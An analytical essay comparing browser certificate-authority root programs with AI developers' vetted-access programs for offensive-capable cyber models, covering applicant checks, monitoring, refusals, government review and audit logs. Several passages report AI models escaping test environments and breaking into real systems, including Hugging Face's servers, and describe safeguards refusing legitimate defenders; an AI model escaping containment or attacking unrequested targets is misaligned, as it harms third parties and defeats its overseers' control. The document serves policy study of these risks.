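People can overrule a vendor's list on their own devices. To add a CA, they obtain its root certificate, check the certificate's fingerprint against one from a source they trust, and import the certificate into the operating system or Firefox. They can also reject a CA that Mozilla accepts by changing its trust settings, and Mozilla links to instructions for both. A company can install a root, even one that Google has distrusted, on all its computers at once.

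This works well for a company whose 500 employees use an internal payroll site. It rarely helps bank.example, which doesn't control its customers' devices. A new customer would see the warning before any instructions from the bank. If the bank asked customers to install a root, it would also teach them to obey the same request from a thief, who could then intercept their traffic as Kazakhstan's government did. When Google removed Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, it told public websites that they would eventually need a certificate from another CA.

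### The argument over legitimacy

The first argument for private root programs is that ordinary users can't assess CAs themselves. *OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026) makes this point and finds that Mozilla's admission requirements are more rigorous and transparent than the EU's criteria for qualified providers, with stricter audits and more public oversight. Browser vendors can also act faster than governments, as they did against DigiNotar.

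Defenders can add that a vendor answers to its users, who may leave if it fails to protect them. This pressure is probably weak, because few people know which CAs their browser trusts.

Critics object that nobody gave these companies a mandate. Purushothaman and colleagues observe that each vendor sets its own standards. A CA can therefore comply with its own country's law, pass its audits and still lose its business because of a foreign company's judgement. Supporters of the EU law accused Mozilla of defending the browsers' monopoly on making rules outside any regulatory system. DigitalTrust made a more specific version of the same objection when it complained of bias and unfair procedure.

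Some critics agree with the vendors' decisions. Ryan Hurst, who had defended Google's 2025 removals on Unmitigated Risk, wrote in reply to Palmer a week later that the industry still treats the governance of critical infrastructure as voluntary coordination. He wants a clear mission and strategy, with regularly updated threat assessments, so that CAs don't have to reconcile court orders with technical rules by themselves.

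A refused CA may not get a fair hearing even from a vendor with a good security record, and governments would not necessarily choose CAs better just because vendors lack a mandate. Vendors could keep the power to block a CA immediately if someone else reviewed the decision afterwards. Article 45a has a similar arrangement for QWACs, but the reviewer is the national body that supervises the provider, while Mozilla's appeal committee is part of Mozilla. Reviewers independent of both the vendor and the supervisor would be most useful in cases like DarkMatter's, where Mozilla had months to decide and much depended on how it judged disputed facts.

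## How AI developers choose cyber defenders

OpenAI and Anthropic block many security requests from ordinary customers because a defender and an attacker can ask for the same thing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". The sender may want to fix the code or break into a system that runs it. Both companies therefore run trusted-access programs that check the customer as well as the request, and relax the blocks for customers who pass.

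### From chosen partners to open applications

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity to have fewer requests blocked, and a limited set of organizations tried more permissive models. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the program would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The most thoroughly vetted customers could also request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's main model trained to refuse less security work. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) listed 17 participants, eight of them large financial firms.

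Since August, OpenAI has granted access through two tiers of its Daybreak program. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for specialists who develop attacks to test systems. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its strongest security model, on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), only a select group of Red customers could use the model at first, though OpenAI planned to extend it to all of them.

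Anthropic began more narrowly, giving about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April through Project Glasswing so that they could look for weaknesses in their own software. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 more in June, in over 15 countries, but named none of them. Anthropic chose organizations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

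Anthropic also ran a Cyber Verification Program, which at first only reduced the blocks on its less powerful models. In October it opened three tiers that include the Mythos models and moved Glasswing's members into the top tier. By December, every tier included Mythos 5.2. An independent researcher with an ordinary paid subscription can now apply to use a stronger model than the one Anthropic reserved for about 50 organizations in April, though with more safeguards than a specialist team would have.

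### What applicants have to show

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the public guide for applicants, describes the tiers as follows:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks on systems, writing attack tools | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
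| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

Suppose an online retailer has a red team, a group of employees who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses. To use Claude for this work, the retailer would go through these steps:

1. An administrator applies from the company's account and gives its legal name, address and registration number.
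2. The company proves that it has a security program. It can use a current certificate under the security standard ISO/IEC 27001, for instance, or show that it has paid outsiders for reporting flaws for at least a year.
3. It names the team and its leader, gives the approximate headcount, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.
4. It shows that the team is competent, through professional certifications, published research or a test report with the sensitive parts removed.
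5. It attests to its own precautions, which include background checks, company-controlled devices and a login method that resists phishing.

If the retailer already qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that tier while Anthropic reviews the rest. After approval, the retailer can add only members of the team it named.

A commercial testing firm may need just one piece of evidence, such as a recent credit in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence can instead show that it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers, has public information about its services and has done recent work. A new firm with excellent staff but no public record would have to wait. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. They can't apply for the two higher tiers.

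OpenAI also accepts individuals and organizations. In April, individuals verified their identity online while companies applied through an account representative, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026). OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" that month. Its August announcement lists identity checks, account security and legal attestations, but does not say what evidence a team needs for Daybreak Red. An applicant reading both companies' announcements could therefore prepare a much better case for Anthropic than for OpenAI.

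These checks can establish who applicants are and what they have done, but not what they will do with the model. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it doesn't expect the extra information to prevent all misuse. On the same form, it asks whether the applicant is a government body or is working for one.

### What approval unlocks

OpenAI restricts security work by training its models to refuse some requests and by running separate software that screens requests and can block them. Daybreak Blue removes the screening for approved customers. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained to refuse fewer requests.

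For the riskiest work, almost everything depends on getting into Red. OpenAI tested how often its models complete advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

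OpenAI picked these requests because they are hard to distinguish from an attacker's, so the figures are weak evidence of Blue's value for everyday defense. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example from May in which a user asked for an exploit, or working attack code, for a published flaw in common web software. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the exploit but refused to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for the job and tested it on a practice server.

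Neither company lifts every restriction. In all three tiers, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Its approval normally covers only a customer's own code and systems. A security company that wants to use Claude for its clients must apply again for each service.

Anthropic approves such services only if the clients never give the model instructions or see its raw output. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that an attacker with direct access can try to steer a model towards harm. Someone who receives only a suggested repair has far less to work with. In August, Anthropic therefore began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans customers' code and returns a list of flaws and fixes.

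OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. It names 16 partners, including Accenture, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, that can use OpenAI's security models on their customers' behalf but can't pass on the models themselves. This helps organizations that have no specialists of their own. It also means many defenders will benefit from the strongest models only if they buy from a company that OpenAI or Anthropic has approved.

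### Watching the people who get in

A criminal who can't pass the checks may try to take over the account of someone who has passed them. Since September 1, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys, small devices that confirm a login. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace, at least every seven days, the digital keys that let their programs reach Claude, so a stolen key soon stops working. From December 15, it will no longer allow long-lived keys in that tier.

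Both companies also monitor what approved customers do. Anthropic normally stores their data, but organizations that already have an exemption from storage can keep it for internal work. This leaves Anthropic less to examine if it later suspects one of them. Anthropic also has people review requests its automatic systems flag. The cloud service Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support this human review, so most Bedrock customers can't join. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit access for customers whose data it couldn't see.

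Monitoring has to cover the models too, because a model can attack something its user never told it to. OpenAI acknowledges that reducing safeguards increases the danger from "misuse or misalignment", and recommends running security work in environments isolated from the open internet. It also urges customers to turn on a feature that reviews risky actions before the model carries them out. GPT-6 Cyber came after a summer in which models had escaped from test environments and hacked real systems. OpenAI said it had trained the new model to be more cautious about what users intend (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). Vetting customers does not address this risk, because an honest team could cause such an incident by accident.

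### Refusals, removals and appeals

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can also remove those who serve clients without approval. The guide describes no notice period, hearing or appeal. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, and can meanwhile keep any lower tier Anthropic has approved.

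Reapplying works well if the problem was a missing certificate, but helps much less if Anthropic objects to something the applicant can't change. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed general reasons for refusal, including several that applicants couldn't change. Anthropic said it was more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the capabilities on or put them to other uses. It also considered whether an applicant's country might force the applicant to hand over access. By early December, the guide no longer included the list, so a refused company couldn't find these criteria there, though Anthropic may still apply them.

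OpenAI's August announcement doesn't cover how the company withdraws access, whether it explains refusals, or whether anyone can appeal.

Outsiders learn little about individual decisions. OpenAI has named dozens of participants and partners, but it counted hundreds of teams as early as April. In these announcements, neither company says how many applicants it has refused or customers it has removed, so outsiders cannot use them to check whether similar organizations get similar decisions.

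### The government's part

On June 2, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Glasswing's expansion, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine a powerful new model before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Taking part is voluntary. Officials had until August to determine which models the order covered, using a classified test of cyber abilities.

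Ten days later the government used a much stronger power when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the version with stronger safeguards, which Anthropic had just released to the public. The administration said military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might misuse the models. Anthropic shut off both models for all users.

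On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for selected American organizations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. A source told Reuters that there were more than 100. Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that the government didn't disclose how it had vetted them or why it chose them. Foreign organizations still had to wait, although Anthropic had extended Glasswing to more than 15 countries only weeks earlier.

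OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day but, at the government's request, only to a small group of partners, whose identities it shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." By July 8 the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said that the administration was now deciding which companies got early access to new models. The report notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made these choices themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approved private companies' releases.

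The administration completed its rules for the voluntary reviews in August but kept them secret. They were still unpublished on October 13, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models they covered and who had been allowed to read them. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), large companies had seen the rules but most open-source developers had not. A developer that knows the tests can prepare for them, so the secrecy favors established companies.

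Critics on the left and the right reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order made licensing compulsory in practice. Conner had made the same case in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, noting that the order's text says it does not authorize any such requirement. Conner also warned that an administration could secretly name one political party a "trusted partner" and exclude the other. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would be hard to detect without published rules. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to require disclosure and let companies challenge the decision in court.

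The government also helps review every new application for Specialized Access in Anthropic's program. A company that wants to test a power grid therefore has to satisfy both Anthropic, which publishes what applicants should prepare, and government officials, whose criteria the company may never see.

### What gating buys

The main argument for restricting these models is that it gives the owners of important software time to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tools. Anthropic predicted in June that other developers would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. Glasswing's partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

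Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-6 Cyber because it feared the model could greatly strengthen attacks in the wrong hands. When OpenAI had the model reproduce 1,724 flaws in Linux, it turned 948 of them (55%) into working exploits, compared with 166 for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The same skill helped defenders. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla began to fix.

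A head start helps defenders much less if repairs are slow. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them. OpenAI reports on its *Daybreak* overview page that its project for open-source software identified 1,885 possible problems and produced 661 fixes, 458 of which the software's maintainers had accepted. Some of the reports may have been false alarms, and others were probably still waiting for review. But any real flaw left unfixed will still be there when attackers get a comparable model.

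### The kingmakers charge

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies compete to find flaws and stop attacks quickly, so a company with access to a restricted model may be able to sell products that its rivals can't match. AI developers also profit, because selective access lets them charge for models they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone.

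OpenAI seems uneasy about this power. It wrote in April that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised to rely more on automatic checks. These would leave less room for favoritism, but OpenAI would still choose what they measure. It also decided which partners could build products on its models and which customers got GPT-6 Cyber first.

Both companies have tried to reach defenders who have less money. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidized access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. These offers address the complaint that only rich companies can afford the models, but they don't help organizations that fail the vetting, and the developers also choose who receives them.

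Anthropic's list of accepted evidence is a better answer to the charge. A small testing firm can now see what it has to prove, whereas an organization that wanted to join Glasswing in the spring had little guidance beyond the example of existing members. The list would be more useful if Anthropic told rejected firms which requirement they had failed.

### When restrictions hold back defenders

Another objection is that restrictions mostly slow down people who obey them. By August, many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said its blocks would catch some legitimate security work, and it still warns approved customers to expect some mistaken refusals. Criminals don't have to apply to either company, and OpenAI predicted in February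 that many capable models would soon be widely available, including open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring.

Delays can hold defenders back. Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps, a security company with early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose both the customer and the quotation, so this is weak evidence about typical results. Anthropic's own figures are better evidence that delays matter. In June it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had about 200 members at the time.

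The strength of the objection depends on how far freely available models lag behind the restricted ones. If attackers can't get a comparable model, a restriction denies them a real advantage, which may justify the harm to excluded defenders for a few months. Once attackers can get one, the restriction protects almost nobody and still keeps honest teams waiting. This supports tightly controlling access to each new model for a short period, then expanding it quickly.

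Anthropic's program has roughly followed this course, from about 50 chosen partners in April to open applications in October. But the wait starts again with each stronger model. When GPT-6 Cyber came out in November, not all the customers OpenAI had already approved for Daybreak Red could use it immediately.

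## Where the comparison with AI access fails and what carries over

Root programs and AI trusted-access programs both let a private company decide whom to trust with something dangerous. Hardly anyone seems to have compared the two directly. Zeltser's *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* comes closest. Zeltser argues that the web survived repeated CA failures because of observability, short-lived credentials and active enforcement, and suggests applying the same patterns wherever people delegate trust. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out how a developer could choose which defenders get powerful models. How much AI developers can learn from root programs depends on how the two kinds of program differ, and several of the differences each make a specific root program practice less effective for AI access.

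### Vouching for others and using a tool

When a browser vendor admits a CA, users' software accepts the certificates that CA signs for any website. An approved defender, such as a hospital security team with access to GPT-6 Cyber, gets no such authority over other people's computers. The team could still attack someone, but it would have to get past the victim's own defenses.

This weakens the case for Google's rule that a member's value to the public must exceed its risk. The rule suits CAs because every user bears the risk of every CA. A hospital that only wants to protect itself shouldn't have to show that the public will benefit. The developer can ask the narrower question of whose systems the applicant has permission to test.

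To enforce the answer, a developer could adapt the idea of name constraints and keep a list of the systems each customer is allowed to attack. Before its model tried an exploit on portal.hospital.example, the developer could check that the customer controls the domain as CAs do, by asking the customer to add a random value to the domain's records. OpenAI expects to broaden access as it gets better at verifying organizations and holding them to approved uses. But a domain check wouldn't work for software that a team studies offline, or for medical devices on an internal network. An intruder who had already taken over the hospital's domain could also pass it.

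The comparison with CAs fits better when the customer provides services to other organizations. If a security firm uses Claude for 40 clients that Anthropic hasn't vetted, a bad firm could harm all of them. It therefore makes sense to consider such a customer's wider effects, as root programs do with their members.

### Who sees what an approved member does

Website certificates are public, so Andrew Ayer could find faults at Let's Encrypt and Symantec without asking either company for access. A security team's prompts may contain private code, passwords and descriptions of unfixed flaws. Publishing them would help attackers, so the public sees almost nothing of what approved defenders do.

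The developer, however, sees much more than a browser vendor does. Google can see that a CA issued a certificate, but it doesn't watch the CA's staff at work. Anthropic normally stores what approved customers ask and what Claude replies. It plans to let eligible organizations keep this data in cloud storage they control, which would protect their secrets but could make Anthropic's reviews depend more on their cooperation.

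Outsiders therefore can't check the customers and can't easily check the developer. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) point out in *Beyond Glasswing* that restricted access makes it hard to verify a developer's claims about its model's capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a partial replacement for public scrutiny: giving outside experts deep, secure access to confidential information so they can verify a developer's safety and security claims. These auditors could also check whether similar applicants got similar decisions. As with CA audits, much would depend on who chose and paid the auditors.

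The hash tree from Certificate Transparency could help these auditors, even with secret contents. No AI developer is known to keep such a log of its access decisions, but it could work like this:

1. The developer writes a record of each decision, including the evidence and the reason, and adds a long random number.
2. It hashes the records and combines the hashes into a tree, as certificate logs do.
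3. It publishes only the top hash, perhaps once a week, and gives each applicant its own record with an inclusion proof.
4. An auditor reads the records in private and recalculates the top hash.

If the developer later rewrote a reason, the hashes would no longer match. The random number stops outsiders from confirming a guess about a record, such as a particular firm's refusal, by hashing the guess.

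The tree can't show that a reason was honest when it was written. Browsers enforce logging by rejecting unlogged certificates, but for AI access, only the developer's own systems could block an unlogged customer. A favored company could therefore get access without a record and have no reason to complain, though a refused applicant would at least notice if it received no record.

### Why six weeks of discussion won't work

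Mozilla had 30 root requests on its books in March 2026. A month later OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported. The root programs discuss each application for six weeks and run at most three discussions at once. That allows 3 × 52 ÷ 6, or 26, a year. With different numbers of applicants, the same procedure would require:

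| Applicants | Years at three discussions at once | Simultaneous discussions needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 300 | 11.5 | 35 |
| 3,000 | 115 | 347 |
| 200,000 | 7,692 | 23,077 |

The second and third rows are cautious readings of "hundreds" and "thousands". The last row is a cautious reading of Anthropic's estimate that hundreds of thousands of defenders would probably need the most advanced tools.

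Running more discussions at once wouldn't help without more people to read the applications. Even when GoDaddy planned to cross-sign Certainly, only two outsiders pointed to specific faults. If each of 3,000 applications had two careful readers who spent ten hours apiece on it, the reading would take 60,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for more than 30 people.

The delay would also use up most of the defenders' head start. Ee and Kraprayoon put open-weight models about eight months behind the strongest models. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, cite estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by three to seven months. Mozilla's admission process ideally takes four to eight months. A defender who waited that long for a model might get it just as attackers were downloading something similar.

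Public discussion could still work for the rules and for the organizations whose approval a developer accepts as evidence. A security testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access with, for example, full membership in FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams, or an accreditation from CREST, which assesses testing companies. Anthropic's guide lists about ten such memberships, accreditations and professional certifications. The root programs' procedure could cover all of them in less than six months. Participants could ask how each organization tests its members and whether it has ever expelled one.

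Relying on accreditors is also risky, as Symantec's poorly supervised partners showed. A developer could therefore recheck a random sample of the customers each accreditor had approved. If 2% of 5,000 approvals were bad, a sample of 100 would have about an 87% chance of including at least one. Like the CAs' quarterly self-audits, this would be much more likely to catch a careless accreditor than to catch a single spy.

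### What a list of defenders gives away

Unlike a CA, whose name appears in the certificates it issues, defenders can do their job anonymously, and some may have good reason to. Anthropic said the members it added to Project Glasswing in June came from industries such as power, healthcare and communications but didn't name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

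Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that restricting a model to a few defenders makes those defenders valuable targets. The model is then only as safe as the least secure of the developer, its contractors and its partner organizations. Publishing a list of the partners would help thieves decide whose accounts to try first.

Secrecy has a serious drawback, though, because people outside an AI developer can't investigate customers they have never heard of. Joel Reardon could connect TrustCor to a spyware company because TrustCor's name was public and anyone could search for its officers.

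Being named is also more dangerous for some organizations than others. A security company that advertises its use of GPT-6 Cyber loses nothing if OpenAI lists it, while a small hospital might attract attackers. A developer could name the firms that serve other organizations, publish only totals by country and sector for everyone else, and show auditors the full list. Outsiders could then examine the firms whose misconduct would affect the most people.

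### Closing an account doesn't erase what it found

Chrome can distrust a CA and reject certificates it issued years earlier, but a customer whose AI account is closed keeps everything the model has already produced. Suppose a model finds a flaw in hospital scheduling software on Monday, and the developer learns on Friday that the customer is a criminal. Closing the account prevents the customer from using it to find more flaws, but the customer still knows about the first one. Distrusting a CA has a similar limit, since blocking DigiNotar didn't recover the emails and passwords that interceptors may already have read.

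Cut-off-date distrust, which spares a CA's older certificates, has no useful equivalent for AI access. An AI developer can't cancel what a customer has already found, and each day of access may add new findings. The developer should therefore suspend a customer it seriously suspects first and hear the arguments afterwards. That would be hard on an honest team responding to an attack, so the review would have to be quick.

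Unlike a browser vendor, the developer can search a customer's sessions, if it has stored them, for flaws the model found and warn the affected software's maintainers. They may then be able to fix a flaw before the customer exploits it. Customers exempt from storage leave no such record, which is a strong reason to grant few exemptions at the higher tiers.

Another approach is to give customers only finished results, as Anthropic does with Claude Security. Some risk remains, because an attacker can work backwards from a patch to find the faulty code. The product reduces this risk because it is meant for code the customer owns.

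### What a refusal costs

If Mozilla refuses a CA, a bank can buy its certificate from another CA without its customers noticing, so the refusal mostly harms the refused CA. But a defender who is refused access to an AI model may stay exposed to attack, along with everyone who depends on it, or may turn to a model that no developer monitors.

Something similar happened to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the company's servers. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) recounts how Hugging Face's security team gave the evidence to commercial AI services, whose safeguards blocked the work because it contained attack commands and malicious code. The team then ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines and used it to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded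 events in hours instead of the usual days.

Ondrejka is an executive at Onebrief, which sells AI software to military commands, and acknowledges a commercial interest in the access rules. But the account of the blocked requests comes from Hugging Face's disclosure. Ordinary safeguards stopped the team, so the case is better evidence of the need to approve defenders before an emergency than of how well vetting works. Even Anthropic's two-day target for its lowest tier would be a long wait during a break-in.

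Kathleen Wilson's comparison of Mozilla to a loan guarantor, in the DarkMatter case, depends on how the costs of the two possible mistakes compare. Let *p* be the chance that an applicant will misuse its access, *H* the extra harm if it does, and *B* the benefit lost if the developer refuses an honest applicant. On average, admission does more good than harm if

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *H*, or equivalently *p* < *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*).

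If misuse would do 99 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal, the developer should refuse anyone with more than a 1% chance of misusing the model. If it would do nine times as much, the limit rises to 10%. *B* is usually tiny for a new CA because other CAs can serve the same websites, so a modest suspicion can justify refusal. It may be large for a hospital's defenders. *H* includes only harm that the applicant couldn't have done with another model, so it shrinks as open-weight models catch up.

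Nobody can measure these quantities well, and *H* could be enormous for a model that could disable a power grid. But the formula shows why Mozilla's "reasonable suspicion" standard may suit the most dangerous tier but be too strict for basic defensive work.

Developers also shouldn't refuse AI access to some weak applicants. A root program can turn away a badly run CA because the public seldom needs any particular CA. *Asymmetry by Design* rates defenders by maturity (how securely and competently they could use a model) and criticality (how much depends on them). It puts critical organizations with low maturity among the first that developers should help. But it also recommends minimum standards for advanced access, such as moderately good security, which some of those organizations would fail.

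Admission alone does little for such organizations. A CA mainly needs browsers to accept its root, but a hospital needs people who can use the model and act on what it finds. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note that hospitals run their systems all day and can't interrupt them for every repair. They also estimate that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to help pay for suitable tools and for engineers to work alongside hospital staff.

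### Developers who sell what they ration

Mozilla and Microsoft don't charge CAs to be listed, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell the access they ration. A developer may be tempted to approve a large customer too easily, or to keep a model scarce while it sells at a high price. Browser vendors that run CAs also have a conflict of interest, but certificates are a sideline for them, while selling access to models is the AI developers' main business. AI developers could keep sales staff out of vetting decisions and let auditors compare approval rates for large and small customers.

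AI developers also lack the shared institutions that root programs have. No body like the CA/Browser Forum is known to set minimum rules for vetting cyber defenders, and developers have no shared database like the CCADB. A testing firm must therefore qualify with each developer separately. A customer that Anthropic removes for misuse could then apply to OpenAI, which might not know about the removal.

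A shared list of banned customers would close that gap, but one mistaken entry could cut an honest firm off from every leading model. The list could also raise competition concerns. A safer arrangement could follow the CCADB, which stores evidence and leaves each vendor to make its own decision. AI developers could share proof of identity, accreditations and confirmed incidents, and let applicants see and correct their files. If one developer wrongly refused a firm, another could still accept it.

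The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that access limits concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies, though it accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. A rule-making body run only by the leading developers could concentrate power further. CAs have votes in the CA/Browser Forum, so a comparable body for AI access should give defenders votes too.

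### A hospital security firm with a state shareholder

Suppose CareShield, an invented security firm with 60 employees, protects 40 hospitals. A foreign government's investment fund owns 30% of CareShield's voting shares and appoints two of its seven directors. CareShield wants to use a Mythos model to carry out authorized attacks on its clients' networks, so that it can fix weaknesses before criminals find them.

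If an AI developer reviewed CareShield as a root program reviews a CA, it would go through these steps:

| Step | Root program's question | CareShield's evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Whom would admission benefit? | Contracts with 40 hospitals | How much risk the benefit justifies |
| Competence | Do the audits and practice statement meet the rules? | An accreditation and past test reports | Whether skilled testers will keep secrets |
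| Ownership | Who controls the applicant, and what else do they own? | Share register, shareholder agreement, the fund's list of holdings | How much informal influence the fund has |
| Public discussion | Does anyone object? | Private references from hospitals | What a stranger might have noticed |
| Monitoring | Do the public logs show a fault? | Prompts and answers stored by the developer | What staff do with a finding afterwards |
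| Removal | Which certificates should stop working? | A list of flaws found in past sessions | Who has already seen them |

Under Anthropic's published rules, CareShield might gain access quite easily. It would verify itself as a business, and one suitable accreditation in its own name could support its application for Red Team Access. It would submit a separate application to serve the hospitals, which a company officer would have to approve. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for such services in about a week.

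Anthropic's public guide doesn't mention a list of shareholders, but a separate rule covers some foreign owners. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* bars organizations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its products, such as China. The rule is meant to prevent control from those places, so a smaller holding might also count, but 30% is well below the 50% threshold. The rule doesn't apply if the fund comes from a country where Anthropic offers its products.

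Mozilla would look more closely at the owner. The fund's 30% of the votes would count as control if local law set the threshold at 25%, but not if it were 50%, unless the fund could choose most of the directors or direct the company in some other way. Mozilla would also ask whether the fund finances makers of surveillance software, and whether its government scores badly on corruption or internet freedom. An AI developer could ask CareShield the same questions.

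The answers might still not settle the matter. Mozilla weighs several concerns together but doesn't say how much each one counts, so a developer can't use its method to decide whether 40 protected hospitals outweigh a state shareholder. *Asymmetry by Design* has the same problem, since it considers both the hospitals' importance and the applicant's foreign ties. The most useful evidence about the fund may also be secret. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note that AI developers lack the government's classified information about threats, and Anthropic's guide mentions government help only with applications for its highest tier.

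Mozilla would treat it as a warning sign if a CA's sister company wrote tools for breaking into networks. An applicant for Red Team Access has to show that it does this kind of work, with permission, so the same sign would count against qualified applicants. The developer must therefore judge whom the firm attacks and on whose authority, because the skill doesn't show what the firm intends.

The fund could ask one of its directors what CareShield had found in the hospitals' networks, without misusing the model. The prompts would look normal, and the developer couldn't see the conversation. CareShield could bar both directors from client findings, and an auditor could check who had opened the files but couldn't rule out a private conversation.

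A root program could admit such an applicant, refuse it or limit the domain names it could issue certificates for, but an AI developer has finer choices. It could refuse CareShield and offer the hospitals Claude Security instead, although Claude Security is for code that the customer owns, and hospitals run a lot of software that other companies wrote. It could also give CareShield the defensive tier now and hold back Red Team Access until an auditor had checked the barrier between the fund and the findings.

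The second choice seems better if the ownership checks find nothing worse than the holding itself. CareShield already knows much about its clients' weaknesses, so limited access would add less danger than it first appears, and the hospitals would get some help immediately. If the fund also owned a spyware company, the developer would have good reason to refuse, as Mozilla would.

### Sorting the practices

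The main practices fall into three groups:

| Root program practice | Does it carry over? | Change needed for AI access |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing criteria and usual grounds for refusal | As it is | None |
| Disclosing owners and giving notice of a sale | As it is | None |
| Checking evidence again at regular intervals | As it is | None |
| Blocking compromised keys at once | As it is | None |
| Public discussion | With changes | Discuss rules and accreditors |
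| Public logs | With changes | Keep records private, with published hashes and outside auditors |
| Name constraints | With changes | Limit which systems a customer may attack |
| Common database | With changes | Share evidence about customers in confidence |
| Weighing value against risk | With changes | Count the harm from refusing honest defenders |
| Public incident reports | With changes | Tell the developer first and the public after repairs |
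| Naming every member | No | |
| Cut-off-date distrust | No | |
| Treating a mistaken refusal as nearly harmless | No | |

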